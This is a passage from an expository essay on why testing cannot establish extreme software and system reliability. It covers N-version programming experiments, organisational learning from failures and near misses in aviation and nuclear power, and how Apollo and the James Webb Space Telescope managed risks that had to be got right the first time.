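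The rule also requires testers to recognise every failure and to choose trials that match real use, because three million repetitions of one easy case give almost no evidence about other cases.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Some systems have much stricter targets than one in a million. The failure of a critical system on an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means at most one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed to check a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure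 is too few for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, then asked whether a growth model could shorten the wait. They used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired six programs. In one program the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions, and on the fitted line each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. If the program handled 10 inputs a second, the flight target would require a failure rate below 3 in 10^15 inputs. The model predicts that the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but by then faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

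Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe after watching a system run without failure for a time t₀. If the observer began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system will survive a further time t as

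t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. It would have to run for 10 billion hours without a failure before its chance of failing on a 10-hour flight fell to one in a billion.

An observer who started out more confident would need less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that anyone who ends up believing in extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have believed in it almost as strongly beforehand. They considered whether that earlier confidence could come from good development practice, experience with similar products, mathematical proof or independently written backup programs, and did not think that any of these could justify a figure near one in a billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified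 scientifically.

Use after release can supply more evidence than any test. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate the three billion hours needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion per hour. The airliners would carry passengers all that time without anyone knowing whether they met the target. Aviation can learn this way only because the rest of the fleet survives a crash and can be inspected and repaired.

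These arguments limit what people can know about a system, which may be more reliable than anyone can show. Software does not wear out, and a program without faults will never fail. Many useful reliability targets are also less strict. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

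The time needed also depends on how often the system acts. If a system handles one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for Butler and Finelli's target falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli do not expect this to help much with real-time control, where systems act many times a second and a slower system usually takes longer to process each input.

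### Programs written by separate teams

If nobody can test one program enough, several less reliable programs might be reliable enough in combination. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail is about 3p².

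Butler and Finelli consider a case where each version fails once in a million runs, a figure that three million tests of each version without a failure could support. If the versions failed independently, the voting system would fail about 3 times in 10^12 runs, or roughly once in 100 million hours at one run a second, so a feasible number of tests would provide evidence of extreme reliability. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

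John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment published in 1985 and 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-launch decision. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs, generated to match what Boeing engineers considered realistic use.

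The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed together on some of those. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, two or more should have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

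Shared mistakes do not require copying. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky and each program fails on 10% of those, while no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 in 10,000, because both are at risk on the same tricky inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the general result in 1985. If θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

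P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with a specification only 6 pages long, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. UCLA's own experiment with Honeywell had a 64-page specification and produced six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

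Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had compared faults rather than failures. Different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both programs fail on the same input. As far as Knight and Leveson could find, the UCLA team had never tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA team's long specification also told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson's programmers had more freedom, and every group of failures that coincided more often than chance would predict involved programs from both universities.

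*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study led by Eckhardt, provides stronger evidence than either side's arguments. It used 20 programs from four universities, written using a process similar to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, took part. The study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

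| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 |
| Test inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Average failure rate of a single version | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of three versions voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Highest rate for three versions if failures were independent | 0.0000015 | 0.00011 |

Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. But Knight and Leveson's voting systems still failed at least 27 times as often, and NASA's roughly twice as often, as they would have if their versions had failed independently. An engineer can therefore expect some benefit from separate versions but can't calculate in advance how large it will be.

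The dispute was partly about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, another critic, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same mistake, since different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The better definition depends on the system's job. Joseph's suits a system that can shut down safely when its versions disagree, but a rocket in flight needs a correct answer at once.

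Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and they accepted that results might differ with professional programmers. The experiments also can't show whether independence holds at extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

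For a long time, high cost discouraged further experiments. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again producing many versions of the same program, now that large language models have made programs cheap to write. Programs from one model may well contain the same mistakes, so the number of versions will matter less than how often they fail together.

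### What simulation, safety margins and proof can add

Simulation makes it possible to run millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage in reality, but the 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. Suppose 1 real use in 10,000 involves a situation the simulator omits, and the system fails in a tenth of those cases. It will fail on average once in 100,000 uses, even if it has passed a billion simulated trials. A simulation therefore helps most when its builders can compare it with real operation across the whole range of conditions, but for a new system they don't have the data to do this.

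Safety margins help with hazards engineers have not identified individually. A support designed for five times the expected load will survive many errors in estimating that load. But the margin depends on the part being as strong as its rating. In 2015 the nineteenth Falcon 9 flight failed, and SpaceX engineers concluded that a steel strut inside a propellant tank had broken. Everett and Dezfuli recount that the strut was certified for 10,000 pounds of force and was carrying about 2,000. When SpaceX tested thousands of similar struts, several broke well below their rating, and the steel in some had a faulty grain structure. The company stopped using that type of strut and decided to pull-test each replacement before installing it.

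Software rarely has a margin of this kind. A beam under slightly too much load usually bends a little further, but a number that exceeds its storage limit by one can stop a program completely. The same error will also stop an identical backup, as happened on Ariane 5.

Mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester would think of trying. In formal verification, engineers write the specification in a precise language and prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A 2011 study provides good evidence that this works. Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated code to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and found errors in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, a compiler whose central parts had been proved correct, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

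A proof that software meets its specification can ensure that a system works only if the specification is right, the hardware behaves as described and the proof contains no mistakes. Ariane 5's guidance units met their specification when they shut down after a software error, so a correct proof that they would do so would not have prevented the loss of the rocket.

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2012 how proof and testing can support each other. Suppose a complex main system has a much simpler backup, and either can prevent an accident alone. If the backup is perfect, it never fails, so the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most

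P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the main system. If a proof justifies 99% confidence that the backup is perfect, multiplying that rate by the remaining 1% doubt gives a failure rate of one in a million for the two systems together. Under the 3/n rule, supporting that rate by testing alone would take 100 times as many trials. However, the 99% is a judgement about the proof and its assumptions, which no run of successful trials can confirm. The multiplication also requires the doubts about the two systems to be unrelated, and they are related if the same people misunderstood the hazard when they wrote both specifications.

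## Whether organisations learn from failures, near misses or successes

Models of reliability growth assume that a team fixes the faults it finds, but an organisation first has to decide which events to investigate. Organisations nearly always investigate a crash, but they may not investigate a fault on a flight that lands safely, even if that fault could have caused a crash. If organisations improve mainly after disasters, they will learn least about technologies for which even one disaster would be unacceptable.

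### Rocket launches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the history of orbital launches to compare what organisations learn from failures and from successes. *Making the Most of Failure* (strategy+business) reports that the study's sample covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (Winnipeg Agilist, 2012) instead reports 443 failures among 4,663 launches by 36 organisations. By either count, a little over 9% of launches failed.

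Madsen and Desai used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a launch failing depended on several factors, mainly the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while earlier successes made little difference.

They also estimated how quickly the benefit of each kind of experience faded. After a year, 89% of the benefit from failures remained, but only 34% of the benefit from successes. At the same rate, about 70% of the benefit from failures and 4% of the benefit from successes would remain after three years. These percentages describe how quickly the statistical connection between past events and later results weakened. They didn't test what the engineers remembered.

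The size of a failure also mattered. According to strategy+business, organisations gained little new knowledge from small failures or near misses.

Seradata's raw counts seem to conflict with Madsen and Desai's finding, since new rockets that failed on their first flight also failed more often on their second. Madsen and Desai tried to separate learning from other differences between organisations, such as weaker designs. Their finding is still a correlation, and it depends on how well their statistical method does this.

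### A method that finds learning in random data

Studies of whether organisations learn from failure usually relate each result to the running totals of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, an article in *Strategy Science*, argues that this method can produce signs of learning where there is none.

Suppose someone rolls a die repeatedly and counts each six as a failure. Successes accumulate between one six and the next, so for any given number of past failures, the next failure always comes when the number of past successes is at its highest. The regression therefore associates past successes with a higher risk of failure. Since the real failure rate is constant and both totals keep rising, it offsets this by associating past failures with a lower risk. The running totals also drift over time in a way that ordinary significance tests do not account for,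 so chance results look significant far too often.

In one simulation of 1,000 trials, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, six trials failed. The method estimated that each past failure lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points, an impossible result that was still statistically significant. Most of the other simulated data sets also gave misleadingly significant results.

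The article also examined US liver transplants, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. With the usual method, transplant centres seemed to learn from deaths. But when a computer assigned the deaths at random, the apparent learning was about twice as strong as in the real data.

A simpler test is whether a death makes the same centre's next operation safer. The article found that the next patient's risk of dying within a day was instead about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with a normal risk of about 1.2%. This test could easily miss real learning, because some patients die without anyone having made a mistake, and a centre may take longer to change its practice than the ten operations the article covered after each death.

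The article lists Madsen and Desai's launch study among those that used a version of the standard method. The error the article describes would make failures look instructive and successes look useless or harmful, which is close to what Madsen and Desai found. Their controls and discounting of old experience may have reduced the error, and the article did not reanalyse their data. Their study is therefore weak evidence that organisations learn more from failures than from successes, and the 89% and 34% figures deserve little weight.

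### Airlines and the variety of causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines learn more from some accidents than from others. They studied 310 US airlines, which together had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety, so the category includes many near misses.

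Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured the variety of causes with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with a single cause scores 0. An event with four causes in four different categories scores ln 4, or about 1.39. They calculated the score within each event and across all of an airline's events, using the previous three years and giving recent years more weight.

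Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them. The average was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer, and the same increase across events with 1.66 fewer.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for a common cause instead of blaming the pilot and the workers separately. It found that pressure for on-time departures had made everyone hurry.

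The benefit applied mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The major airlines showed no such effect, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines may have better access to information about other companies' accidents, or face more pressure from regulators to act on it.

The problem with running totals affects the variety finding less, because that finding looks back just three years and does not depend only on how many failures an airline has had. But cause and effect could run the other way, with good learning producing the variety. An airline that fixes each problem will not have the same accident twice, so its remaining accidents will have varied causes, while an airline that fixes nothing may keep having the same accident.

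Across the whole airline sample, airlines whose past events had been more severe went on to have more accidents and incidents. Severe events preceded an improvement only among the specialist airlines. Severe accidents may be more common at airlines that are unsafe for other reasons, but the result does not generally support the idea that bigger failures teach more.

### How people react to lucky escapes

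In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the Space Shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. A few months later, foam caused the loss of Columbia, and the investigation that followed led to 29 recommendations. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that Desai attributes the difference to NASA classifying the Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure.

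*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this explanation in experiments with students, NASA staff and contractors. Participants read about a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who was short of time, skipped an outside review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded without any problems. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the Sun at a favourable angle. In a third, the angle was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost.

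The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the manager who avoided losing the spacecraft by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and rated both well above the one who lost it.

A second set of experiments tested whether lucky escapes lead people to take more risk. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive when a severe dust storm was likely, knowing that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley also told some of them, but not the control group, that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Harvard Business Review, 2011) that about three quarters of the people who knew of the earlier escapes chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

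Feeling safer after several escapes can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks the real risk per storm is equally likely to be 40% or 5%, an average of 22.5%. Crossing three storms safely is much more likely if the risk is 5%, so by Bayes' rule the average falls to about 12%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of reasoning explained their results, and concluded that participants had lowered their sense of danger, though not necessarily by an accurate amount.

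These experiments support a causal claim because the groups differed only in what they read, but the claim is only about individuals making quick decisions in an invented situation. A real organisation may have specialists who examine such events, and people who would be blamed for ignoring them.

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied choices about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risk, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Seeing the event as a disaster that almost happened instead draws attention to how vulnerable people were, according to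 an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk.

*The day after the disaster* (2022) reports a laboratory task in which near misses made participants slightly more cautious about staying in a dangerous region. Near misses therefore do not always encourage risk-taking, but in this task they had a much smaller effect than actually suffering a loss.

### What airlines do with near misses

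Airlines have more experience with near misses than most organisations. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined whether near misses affected airlines' later safety. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

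Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to a plane that rolled along the runway when it should have been stationary, because that had not yet caused an accident. This evidence from real airlines is correlational, but it fits the experimental results. It also suggests that airlines learned from near misses mostly when the hazard had already caused accidents.

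Haunschild and Sullivan found more encouraging results when they analysed incidents separately. Airlines with more past incidents had fewer later on, as did airlines whose past incidents had more varied causes. Neither pattern required an accident. The first result is open to some of the same doubts as other counts of past failures. Changes in reporting could also have affected both results, since a new government computer system greatly increased the number of recorded incidents from 1984.

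The American system for reporting near misses in aviation grew out of a crash that another airline might have helped to prevent. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

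The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. SMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers* credits this protection with bringing in thousands of reports a year that people might otherwise not have filed. It cites a case in Atlanta in which a Delta jet abandoned its take-off to avoid another aircraft, leading to a review of procedures.

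Reports are useful only if people can interpret them. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, according to a review published by LSE, follows air safety investigators who pick out signs of danger from brief and apparently minor lapses. This is good evidence that organisations can use near misses, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevent by doing so. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because it rises when people trust the reporting system more as well as when flying becomes more dangerous.

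The term "near miss" also covers different kinds of event. Georgetown University quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which includes any occurrence short of an accident that could have affected safety. Tinsley and colleagues use a narrower definition, limited to good outcomes that depended on chance. If a backup stops an accident as designed, that is some evidence that the backup works, but if only luck stops it, the protection has failed and the same event may end in an accident next time.

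### Long records from aviation and nuclear power

Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for eleven large US airlines with records for both 1957–60 and 1981–86, and the rate fell at every one. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8, Delta from 10.9 to 1.6, and United from 11.5 to 4.5. The decline was uneven, as United's rate was 1.6 in the period before 1981–86 and then nearly tripled.

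Airlines replaced most of their propeller aircraft with jets during these years, so the figures reflect both learning and a change of equipment. Airbus's accident statistics partly separate the two by sorting jets into four generations. The first includes the Comet and the Boeing 707, and the second brought better automatic flight controls. The third, from the early 1980s, added computer displays and warnings of approaching terrain. The fourth, from 1988, added computers that stop pilots from flying the aircraft beyond safe limits. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before.

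Those improvements incorporated lessons from earlier crashes, but they also depended on better electronics, engines and weather forecasts. Newer aircraft have also flown with better training and air traffic control. The comparison shows that a new design can be safer than a mature one when its builders can draw on a long record, but not how much of that record had to consist of accidents.

The nuclear record is harder to interpret, because there are far fewer reactors than aircraft and serious accidents are rare. Two of the three core-melt accidents described earlier happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years of commercial operation, and only one in the next 11,000. This is weak evidence that the risk fell, because even if it had never changed, at least two of three accidents would have fallen in the first 4,000 of 15,080 reactor-years about 17% of the time. Choosing the dividing line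 after seeing when the accidents happened weakens the evidence further.

Studies that used other lists of accidents disagree about the trend. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting, 2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning, depending on the list. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, 2017) counted events that cost more than $20 million and found that their rate had fallen since the 1970s to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a large drop after Chernobyl.

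The two results are compatible, since minor accidents can become rarer without any detectable change in core melts. Wheatley and colleagues also found that after Three Mile Island, moderate losses became less common, while the largest losses made up a larger share of total damage. This pattern is uncertain because a few huge accidents dominate the calculation. If it is real, the industry got better at preventing the accidents it could most easily learn from, and its remaining risk comes mostly from very rare events.

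The drop came after Chernobyl, and the Shuttle improved in steps after its two losses. This timing suggests that the disasters prompted changes, although timing alone can't prove it.

### Learning without a disaster

A near miss can prevent an accident only if someone notices it, reports it, explains it correctly and acts on the explanation. If an organisation gets each step right 80% of the time, it will correct only about 41% of the hazards that its near misses reveal.

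Dangerous events are hard to notice when nothing breaks. Flight recorders help because they record ordinary flights, so airlines can search the data for unsafe approaches that no pilot thought worth reporting. People also stop noticing events that happen often. Madsen told Claims Journal that airlines should look at events the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common.

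Blame discourages reporting. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Fieldwork by Anita Tucker and Edmondson found that hospitals failed to learn even from the problems nurses dealt with every day. These findings come from interviews and observations rather than measured effects, but they help explain why aviation had to protect people who reported their own mistakes.

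A wrong explanation can make a dangerous system look repaired, as it did when Comet flights resumed after the first crash. Near misses are easier to investigate because the crew and equipment usually survive. But investigators are under less pressure to keep looking after a near miss once someone has found a plausible answer.

Organisations may not act even on a correct warning. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes years of recorded close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, counted 85 between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the aircraft came within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody had used these data to separate the routes before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in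 January 2025, killing 67 people.

*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) argues that many disasters happened because organisations ignored earlier warnings. Some of these warnings were clear at the time, though hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had understood the danger and urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had still not sent the instructions when, eighteen months after the Ohio incident, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor it had also supplied.

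## Projects that had to work the first time

An organisation can learn from near misses only once its system is in use. Some projects could not learn this way because their first full attempt had to succeed. Several did succeed, and their methods are as important to understand as other projects' failures.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy announced that the United States would land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The first crew landed on 20 July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972, as NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* recounts. The first attempt at a landing succeeded, but nearly all the equipment had already flown.

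| Flight | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | Complete Saturn V rocket, no crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar module in Earth orbit, no crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second Saturn V flight, no crew |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in the command module, Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew on a Saturn V, orbit around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew in the lunar module, Earth orbit |
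| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Lunar module to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing, and take-off from the Moon |

The only parts of Apollo 11's mission that no crew had done before were the last 15 kilometres of the descent, the landing, the work on the surface and the take-off from the Moon. NASA's robotic Surveyor probes had already begun landing there in 1966, which settled a worry that a spacecraft might sink into deep dust.

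NASA describes Apollo 4 as a test to prove that the Saturn V could meet its requirements, and that flight went well. On Apollo 6, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart. Engineers traced the trouble to thin fuel lines that fed the engines' igniters. In ground tests, air had frozen onto the lines' flexible joints and damped their vibration. No frost formed in the vacuum of space, and the joints broke. One of the two second-stage engines that shut down was working properly, but crossed wires sent it a shutdown signal meant for its neighbour. Engineers redesigned the lines, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts to the Moon.

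Apollo's worst accident happened on the ground on 27 January 1967, when a fire during a countdown rehearsal killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in a capsule filled with pure oxygen. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's review board found many combustible materials near possible ignition sources and concluded that nobody had identified the severe fire hazard. NASA had used pure oxygen on 16 earlier crewed flights without a fire. It had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel.

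According to American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade*, ordinary air at sea-level pressure would have been safer on the launch pad, but the command module could withstand only about half that pressure in space. Tests showed that fire spread more slowly in pure oxygen at a third of sea-level pressure, the condition in orbit. NASA therefore filled the cabin with a mix of oxygen and nitrogen on the pad and let pure oxygen replace it after launch. It also removed many of the combustible materials and fitted a hatch that opened within seconds. The next crew did not fly until 20 months after the fire.

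The deaths were irreversible, but the programme could recover. Investigators could take the capsule apart, which they could not have done after a fire on the way to the Moon.

A few parts of Apollo had no backup, and engineers kept those simple. The engine that lifted the lunar module off the Moon burned two liquids that ignite on contact and were fed in by gas pressure, so it needed no pumps or igniter. On Apollo 13, spare capacity saved the crew after an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970. Too high a voltage during a ground test had fused the tank's thermostat switches shut, which allowed heat to damage the wiring inside. The astronauts survived on the lunar module's oxygen and power and used its descent engine to steer home. The Apollo 9 crew had already tested pushing both spacecraft with that engine.

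### The estimate of less than 5%

General Electric was the contractor whose Apollo estimate put NASA off numerical risk assessment. It put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%, according to Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo years, who recalled the figure for IEEE Spectrum in 1989. Cohen said that NASA's administrator ended the work because he feared the numbers would do irreparable harm if they became public. Jones gives the same figure in the same words, so his account is probably not independent. Jones also quotes a prediction that 30 astronauts would die before three came back, which implies about a 9% chance of success for each crew.

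Cohen's account leaves open whether the 5% chance of success applied to one mission or to the whole programme. If it applied to each mission, the record refutes it. Apollo crews set out to land seven times and succeeded six. With a 5% chance each time, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. If it applied to the programme, the landings count as a single success, which is weaker evidence against it.

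An estimate of this kind can go badly wrong because it multiplies so many numbers. If a mission needs 1,000 parts to work and each is 99.7% reliable, the chance that they all work is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, but if each is 99.99% reliable, the chance is 90%. Engineers can rarely measure the difference between those two reliabilities for a new part. The estimate may also leave out repairs by the crew and faults that engineers will fix before launch.

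A less extreme estimate fits the record better. *Apollo 11's chance of failure*, an online forum discussion, includes figures from a 1996 paper by the risk analyst J. R. Fragola. These put the chance of working at 88% for the Saturn V, 90% for the command module and 95% for the lunar module. Multiplying them gives about a 1 in 4 chance that a mission would fail, which is consistent with one failure in seven attempts.

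Apollo's record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No astronaut died on the 11 crewed flights, but even with a 24% risk of death per flight, there would have been a 5% chance of no deaths. NASA therefore had good reason to reject General Electric's estimate, but not to conclude that numerical estimates were useless.

Jones argues that Apollo succeeded because fear of failure led to cautious planning and close attention to detail. A pessimistic estimate can turn out to be wrong because engineers respond to it by removing the risks. But Apollo also had ample money, as IEEE Spectrum points out, and we cannot tell from the programme's history how much of its success came from caution and how much from money.

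### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope was too big to fit in any rocket unfolded, so it was launched folded and had to open in space, on its way to an orbit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could have gone to repair it. *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) counts 344 single points of failure, items whose failure alone could end the mission. Of these, 295 involved the unfolding, mostly of the sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court that keep the telescope cold. A NASA official quoted in *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (Many Worlds, 2021) said a Mars landing has about a third as many.

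The sunshield and other folded parts had 178 release devices between them. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, put the reliability of each device at between 0.9994 and 0.9996. If the devices failed independently, the chance that all of them would work lay between

0.9994^178 ≈ 90% and 0.9996^178 ≈ 93%.

These figures rest on cautious assumptions, so the true chance may have been better. The manufacturer originally claimed higher reliability, but did not base that claim on data from tests or earlier missions.

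Webb was too large for a deployment test in a chamber that simulates space, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Engineers instead tested the cold telescope and the warm spacecraft separately and used the results to check computer models of each. They then combined the models to predict how the complete observatory would behave. The team also practised folding a full-size copy of the sunshield and tested a one-third-scale copy in a vacuum chamber to see how well the design blocked heat.

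Those tests exposed faults that could have ended the mission. In November 2017, when engineers first opened the real sunshield, a clip held a cable for too long, and the cable then went slack and looped around part of its neighbour. In 2019 one of the release devices failed to open on its backup circuit. It opened on the main circuit, and both circuits fire in orbit, so the fault alone might have done no harm. But investigators found several previously unknown ways for this type of device to fail, even though engineers regarded it as proven on earlier spacecraft.

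People also introduced faults while building the telescope. An independent board's review (NASA, 2018) describes three cases. Workers cleaned propulsion valves with a solvent that damaged them. A technician miswired a test, and the inspector took his word that it was right. To avoid snagging the sunshield's sheets, someone did not tighten the nuts on its cover enough to lock them, and fasteners came loose when engineers shook the spacecraft with sound. Kalia and colleagues cite a cost of $600 million and a delay of 18 months from human errors of this kind.

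By January 2020 GAO put Webb's total cost at $9.7 billion, up 95% since 2009, and the launch was more than six and a half years late. Young (2018), who chaired the review board, told Congress that the causes of the latest delay included human error, hidden faults and excessive optimism. Webb succeeded partly because its funders were willing to keep paying. A project with a fixed budget or a close competitor might have launched with the cable fault still in place.

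The team also learned from earlier rocket flights. In late 2016, data from other rockets suggested that more air than expected might remain under a rocket's nose cone when the cone fell away. The sudden drop in pressure could have made Webb's folded sunshield billow and damaged the pins that held it. Arianespace, the launch company, measured the pressure on earlier Ariane 5 flights and modified the vents. The work used data from five flights before Webb's, so the testing was done with other payloads aboard.

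Webb launched on 25 December 2021 and finished its 50 major deployments two weeks later. Menzel and colleagues describe several problems during the deployments, although Kalia and colleagues write that they happened "without a single hitch". For example, some switches failed to show that the sunshield's covers had opened. The spacecraft was stable between steps, so the team could stop and investigate. After a trial on the full-size copy, they concluded that the covers were open. A team landing a spacecraft on Mars could not pause like this, because the lander has only about seven minutes to reach the ground.

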